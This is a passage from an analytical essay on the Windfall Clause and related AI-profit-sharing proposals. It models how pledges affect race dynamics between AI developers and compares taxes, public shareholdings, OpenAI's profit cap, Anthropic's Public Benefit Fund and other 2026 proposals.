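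A pledge adds two quantities. The pledged share *t* is the fraction of the prize that the winner donates. "Donation enmity", *d*, measures how bad a firm finds the donation compared with disaster. At 0 the donation is as good to the firm as winning and keeping the money, and at 1 it is as bad as disaster. The payoffs, if there is no disaster, become:

- winner: (1 − *t*) + *t* × (1 − *d*)
- loser: (1 − *t*) × (1 − *e*) + *t* × (1 − *d*)

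The donated part is worth the same to the winner and the loser, so their payoffs differ only because of the part the winner keeps. The firms behave as if enmity had fallen from *e* to *e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*). The runner-up has less reason to overtake, so the leader can take more care.

### What the pledge does in the base case

Bova and colleagues begin with two firms, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. In 56% of such races the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe. In the other 44% the average chance of disaster is 52%, so the overall risk is 22.9%. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.5. Each firm is equally likely to win or lose, so its expected payoff is 0.75 times the 0.771 chance of avoiding disaster, or 0.578.

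If both firms pledge everything, neither gains by overtaking the other, and the risk of disaster falls to zero. Each firm then receives 1 − *d* whoever wins, where *d* is donation enmity. This is more than 0.578 as long as *d* is below about 0.42. Firms can therefore gain by pledging the whole prize, because they no longer risk losing everything in a disaster.

Smaller pledges do much less. The table shows what the paper's equations imply when donation enmity is 0.4.

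| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21.6% | 0.576 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 14.8% | 0.575 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.600 |

A 10% pledge is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets require at profits of 2% of GWP, and it lowers the risk by only 1.3 percentage points. Even if firms valued donating the money as much as keeping it, the risk would be 20.8%. At profits of 10% of GWP, the brackets require firms to donate 18% of profits, which lowers the risk to 20.4%. The firms would also be slightly worse off than with no pledge, since at this donation enmity they gain only by pledging about 64% or more. The model therefore supports a far more demanding pledge than the one in the 2020 report.

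Bova and colleagues also found that firms gain more from a pledge when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the risk without a pledge is 45%, and firms benefit from pledging everything as long as donation enmity is below 0.67. They would then sign even if they disliked the donation more than a rival's victory.

Their claim that firms would not want to back out later is less convincing. They show that once firms know who is ahead, there is usually some pledge that all of them would accept, but it may not be the one they signed. For example, the full pledge in the table gives the leader 0.6. Without it, a leader that is ahead by more than 0.3 would get more than 0.6, which happens in 72% of races. The leader would usually want to back out, so the result depends on courts enforcing the pledge.

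### If some developers do not sign

The model also assumes that every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues would arrange this with an assurance contract, which takes effect only once everyone has joined. That removes the fear of being the only signatory, but it lets any one developer block the agreement. Gan (2026) describes a recent example of joint signing in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In September 2026 six American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and costs far less than a promise to give away the prize, and no Chinese developer is among the six.

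Gan's own model suggests that the prize is worth targeting. In it, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. If racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. If the risk is 25%, it closes 44%. These are averages, because the effect depends on whether the contest is the first or second cause of racing to be removed. The figures are also illustrative, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to match an assumed racing speed. In the same model, one lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow down only partly.

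Bova and colleagues also assume that disaster costs every firm everything. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how much depends on this. In Tan's model of two rivals deciding when to deploy a powerful AI, a disaster hurts both equally whoever causes it, so its size drops out of the choice between leading and following. Sharing the prize restores caution. If *R* is the expected loss from disaster to each side and *I* is the cost of deploying, the loser must receive at least this share:

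*R* / (*I* + 2*R*)

That share is a third of the prize when *R* equals *I*, and 48% when *R* is ten times *I*. Tan presents the Windfall Clause as a way to provide it, but the clause pays a distributor rather than the losing firm, so the losing firm benefits only to the extent that it values what the distributor does.

### When the winner chooses the causes

The most direct criticism of the safety argument is *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Larks expects that a company's managers would decide where the money goes, because "the benefit of humanity" is vague enough to include political causes and humanity as a whole cannot sue. Many technology companies also have weak boards, because the founders hold shares with extra votes. The pledge would then take money from a broad group of investors, including pension funds,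 and give a chief executive control of it.

Ben West illustrated the argument with numbers in a comment that Larks endorsed. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company can spend 10% of its profits. If the company donates half its profits and the chief executive directs the donations, the chief executive can spend 5% personally and give away another 50%. Someone with strong political views might well prefer this. Rivals with opposite views would be more afraid of losing, and any shares they own in the winner through index funds would pay them less. The effect is smaller under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, but if profits equalled 2% of gross world product, the same person would still have 9% of them to spend and another 10% to give away.

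One reply is that all three of O'Keefe and colleagues' sketches send the money to a body outside the company's control. Larks answered that no signatory seemed to have set up such a body, and that if one did, its managers would greatly influence the body's design. The 2020 report partly supports this second point, since it suggests letting firms influence the spending to persuade them to sign.

Larks proposes naming the beneficiaries in advance. If every firm chose the same ones, firms would have much less incentive to race. The options include equal cash payments to everyone, donations to the United Nations, and a special class of non-voting shares. Larks considers none of them ideal, and doubts that supervision by the company's board would help much.

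Bova and colleagues' model can represent both positions. They assume that winner and loser value the donation equally, which is reasonable for an independent fund with fixed aims. Suppose instead that the winner picks the causes and likes them as much as keeping the money, while the loser's donation enmity is *d*. Effective enmity is then:

*e* × (1 − *t*) + *d* × *t*

This is higher than *e* whenever *d* is higher than *e*, so the pledge makes the race more dangerous if losers would rather see the winner keep the money than spend it on its chosen causes. In the base case, if losers rate those causes at 0.8, a 10% pledge raises the risk of disaster from 22.9% to 24.2%, and a 50% pledge raises it to 29%. If the money goes to causes that both firms rate at 0.4, a 50% pledge lowers the risk to 14.8%.

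By this test, equal payments to everyone are the safest of the three designs, because the chief executive of a losing firm receives the same share whichever firm wins. The expert fund would be nearly as safe if signatories had no say in appointing its managers. The AI for Good Fund is the riskiest, because AI firms could sit on its board and help decide which pods get the money.

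## Taxes, public funds, profit caps and share pledges compared

The Windfall Clause works only if companies volunteer. A government could tax the windfall instead, and could start with powers that no charity has.

### Taxing the windfall

Under a tax, elected lawmakers would decide how much to take and how to spend it, and voters could replace them if they chose badly. The tax would cover every company in the government's jurisdiction, so investors could not avoid it by backing a developer that had refused to sign the Clause. Tax authorities can audit accounts, seize assets and prosecute. Lawmakers can also close loopholes, whereas a distributor is bound by the contract's original wording.

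Even today's taxes would raise more than the pledge. If a company earned the $5 trillion in the 2020 report's example and all of it were taxable in the United States, the 21% federal rate would raise $1.05 trillion a year, compared with $488 billion under the pledge's illustrative brackets. At profits of exactly 1% of 2025 gross world product, the tax would raise about $249 billion, roughly 23 times the pledge's $10.7 billion. Deductions and foreign earnings would reduce the tax in practice, but the pledge is still better understood as an addition to taxation than as a replacement for it.

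O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a pledge needs no political majority and can pay people outside the company's home country, whereas taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. This is their best argument, because a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost a job to American AI would have no vote in the United States and little claim on its tax revenue. They also argue that tax revenue tends to do less good than money given to the best philanthropies. That comparison overstates the pledge's advantage, because a distributor with hundreds of billions of dollars a year would soon run out of exceptional projects and have to fund more ordinary ones.

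A global tax could combine a government's powers with worldwide benefits, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a good one should replace the clause. No such tax exists. The 15% minimum tax on large multinationals that more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021 goes to national treasuries, not to a common fund for the world's population. The clause would have to define a good tax, or a signatory could escape the pledge by lobbying for a weak one. A safer rule would reduce the pledge only by the amount the global tax raised for the same beneficiaries.

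Until then, a company could owe both a national tax and its pledged donations. Because the illustrative brackets apply to profit before tax, the two together could take more than 100% of an additional dollar. For example, if a signatory in the 50% bracket faces a 60% tax and cannot deduct its donations, it owes 50 cents to the distributor and 60 cents to the government on each extra dollar it earns, a net loss of 10 cents.

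There are two simple repairs, and both leave the company with 20 cents:

- If the government lets the company deduct the whole donation, the distributor still gets 50 cents and the government gets 30.
- If the pledge applies to profit after tax, the government gets 60 cents and the distributor gets 20.

The first fix needs the government's consent, and in the United States it would mean lifting the 10% ceiling on deductions. The second needs only a change to the contract, but it lets the company's home government take money that would otherwise go to the rest of the world.

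### Owning part of the company

A public fund could own shares in AI companies from the start. It would receive money as soon as the companies paid dividends or the fund sold some shares, even if no company's profits had reached $118 billion. It would also raise more than the pledge if profits were spread across many companies. Ten signatories that each earned 0.9% of GWP would owe about $95 billion in total, but a 5% holding in each would entitle the fund to about $533 billion of their profits, before tax. Shares can also carry votes, which would give the public some influence over how the companies develop AI.

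Companies' existing owners would pay more for this. They give up part of every dollar of profit, even if no windfall ever comes. Ignoring tax, a 5% holding is worth more to the public than the illustrative pledge until profits reach *p*% of GWP, where:

0.05 × *p* = 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1)

The pledge and a 5% shareholding yield the same amount when profits reach about 1.27% of gross world product (GWP), or $1.5 trillion at 2025 levels. Above that point the pledge yields more, because its rate rises with profits while the shareholding stays at 5%.

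A share-based clause is a private contract under which the company gives the distributor shares, or rights to shares, instead of promising cash. This makes the pledge easier to enforce. But a company that reinvests everything it earns may pay no dividends for decades, so the distributor might have to sell its shares early to help anyone, and would then miss much of the windfall.

A company could reduce the early cost by giving the distributor bonds that convert to shares only if its profits reach a windfall level. If they never do, the owners keep their whole stake. The legal form is familiar because banks already issue bonds that convert to shares when the bank gets into trouble.

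Bonds that convert to shares only after a windfall can cost a company's owners less than giving away shares immediately. The saving depends on how much of the company's value comes from the chance of a windfall. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, of which $40 billion reflects that chance. Giving away a tenth of its shares costs the owners $10 billion, while bonds that convert to a tenth of the company only after a windfall cost them $4 billion. If almost all of the company's value reflects the chance of a windfall, the two cost nearly the same.

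A single trigger also means that owners can end up with less when profits rise, which the Windfall Function's brackets prevent. If the bonds convert to a tenth of the company when profits reach 1% of GWP, or $1.18 trillion, the owners keep less at any profit between that level and about $1.31 trillion than they would just below the trigger. Several smaller bonds with different triggers would reduce this problem.

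### OpenAI's profit cap

Profit caps limit what investors can receive and send the rest elsewhere. OpenAI adopted one in 2019, when its nonprofit parent set up a for-profit arm to raise money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

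Like Bostrom's version of the clause, OpenAI's profit cap took every dollar above a ceiling. But the ceiling depended on how much people had invested, not the size of the world economy, so it rose whenever OpenAI raised more investment subject to the cap. Investors who put in $10 billion under a 100-times cap could receive $1 trillion before the cap sent anything to the nonprofit.

OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires average growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI's announcement did not give how many shares the warrant covers.

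Whether the public gained depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Let *C* be the most that all the capped investors together could have received, and *V* the total that OpenAI eventually has to hand out. Leaving aside the warrant and any later dilution, the nonprofit's share is:

- under the cap: nothing until *V* exceeds *C*, and then *V* − *C*
- after the restructuring: 0.26 × *V*

The cap is worth more to the nonprofit than its current 26% share once *V* exceeds about 1.35 times *C*. If *V* were five times *C*, the nonprofit would have received 80% of the total under the cap. The restructuring therefore gave the nonprofit more in ordinary futures and much less in the extreme ones that the Windfall Clause addresses. Not For Private Gain's statement had opposed giving up the public's claim to profits above the cap.

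Even so, until OpenAI's annual profit passes 13% of gross world product, or nearly $16 trillion, the foundation's 26% stake entitles it to more of that profit than the pledge's illustrative brackets would take.

The cap also shows why a distributor should be independent. The nonprofit was entitled to the excess profits, but it also controlled the company and needed investors' money to pay for its research. An outside distributor would have had much less reason to trade away its claim.

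### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced a share pledge on October 18, 2026, shortly before it applied to sell shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), 5% of the company's shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. Anthropic suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay specific groups of people directly, and gave AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

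The transfer has since happened, at least on paper. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic's October 26 share registration filing, in which the company reported contributing 846,840,960 shares. Anthropic did not mention a stockholder vote in the filing, and Token Runner could not confirm that one took place. Anthropic (2026) completed its initial public offering on November 20 at $83 a share, which makes the fund's holding worth about $70 billion. Some press reports had suggested $100 billion when they expected a higher valuation.

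The offering price also sets the baseline for later additions. The first milestone is 50% above it, or $124.50, followed by $186.75 and about $280. The closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, which prevents a brief spike from counting. Token Runner adds up the steps to get maximum stakes of roughly 7%, 9% and 11%. The true figures would be slightly lower, because issuing new shares to the fund also increases the total. If Anthropic issued no other shares, the fund's stake after *n* additions of 2% would be:

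1 − 0.95 ÷ 1.02ⁿ

That gives 10.5% after three additions and about 14% after five, when the share price would be more than seven times the offering price. The proportion rises as the company grows, as it does under the Windfall Function, but it follows the share price instead of profit, and the board decides on each increase.

The main weakness is that Anthropic controls the fund, a limited liability company it wholly owns. Until Anthropic's board approves a separate governance structure, the board decides what the fund pays out, and it may donate or sell the shares. Cellini (2026), in *A Share of the Rent*, objects that the public is only the named beneficiary while the company keeps the fund. He adds that American private foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year, which would be about $3.5 billion for this fund, but a limited liability company has no such duty.

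The objection is strong. A company that moves shares to its own subsidiary has not yet given anything away, and Anthropic does not count the shares as outstanding in its accounts while the fund holds them. No outside distributor has a contractual claim to them. As Anthropic argues, this arrangement makes it easier to switch between kinds of giving, but the same flexibility would let a later board give slowly or choose causes that suit the company.

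Outsiders have some influence through Anthropic's board. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic's mission, elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the other three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so they should care less than shareholders do about keeping the money in the company. But they have no direct say over grants.

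The fund's own shares are in a non-voting class, but shares in that class generally gain votes when an unaffiliated owner acquires them. Giving them to an independent charity could therefore transfer some influence as well as money.

Anthropic also says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Only a quarter of that is the new fund, and the rest comes from the co-founders' pledges to donate 80% of their holdings and from a programme in which the company matches shares that employees pledge. About half of the staff take part in the programme, which cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. These gifts could do a lot of good, but they do not create one common fund with fixed beneficiaries.

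### Shares for governments and children

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would automatically give Americans a stake in AI companies. In July, according to Cellini, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, as part of a wider arrangement in which the government would hold 5% of each leading AI developer. The OpenAI stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. By late October Cellini had found no sign of progress.

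Elon Musk made a more direct promise on October 19, the day after Anthropic's announcement. He said he would give one of his SpaceX shares to every child in America in 2027, and that it would be "the first of many". SpaceX had taken over his AI company, xAI, in February. At $146.03 a share, the gift to about 72 million children would total roughly $10.5 billion.

President Trump said the shares would go through Trump Accounts, government-backed investment accounts for children. Families cannot refuse a gift of shares to these accounts, and they must generally hold the shares for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. A week after the promise, Musk had not explained which children would qualify or how they would receive the shares. Cellini objects that the donor chooses the asset and the timing, so a private gift comes to look like public policy.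 The gift would also barely affect control of SpaceX, since Musk has more than 82% of the votes and would lose about a tenth of a percentage point.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, S.4825, introduced in June 2026, goes much further. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Sanders's office estimates that the shares would create a public fund worth about $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm the public, and the companies would have to separate their AI businesses from their other operations.

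Cellini notes that this is the only one of the four recent offers and proposals that attaches control to the shares. That is an advantage if the public worries about what AI companies do as well as what they earn. But the bill would take half of the companies' shares from their present owners even if no company earned a windfall, and it would need a majority in Congress. A one-time tax could also miss developers that became large later. And a government that owned half of the industry would lose money whenever its safety rules reduced profits. A 5% stake would create the same conflict on a smaller scale.

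### How the proposals compare

The table applies five tests to the main cases. All the cases came before any AI company had earned a windfall, so they differ only in the other columns.

| Proposal | Made before the windfall | Legally binding | Grows with profit | Independent of the firm | Open to people worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020 design) | Yes | Yes, once signed | Yes, at a rising rate | Yes, if signatories do not control the distributor | Yes |
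| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | Yes | Yes, until OpenAI removed it | Yes, above the cap | No | Yes, in principle |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Yes | Yes, it holds the shares | Yes, through share value and the warrant | No, it controls OpenAI | Yes, in principle |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | Only partly, and additions are optional | Yes, through share value | No | Possible, but not guaranteed |
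| 5% US stake in OpenAI | Yes | No, only discussed | Yes, through share value | Yes | No |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | Yes | No, only promised | Yes, through share value | Yes, once children own them | No |
| Sanders's bill | Yes | Only if it becomes law | Yes, through share value | Yes | No |

The proposals that put the money under public control would mainly benefit Americans. The two company-linked funds could help people anywhere, but they leave the company and the fund closely tied. Only the Windfall Clause could pass all five tests, but it is only a design and still needs a company to sign it and an organization to distribute the money.

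None of the company commitments in the table is a Windfall Clause as O'Keefe and colleagues defined it, because none binds a company to donate a set part of its extreme profits. No AI company is publicly known to have signed one. This is based on the best-known public commitments, not a systematic check of companies' filings and private contracts, so a company could have signed one unnoticed. A secret pledge would be strange, though, because it would earn the company no goodwill.
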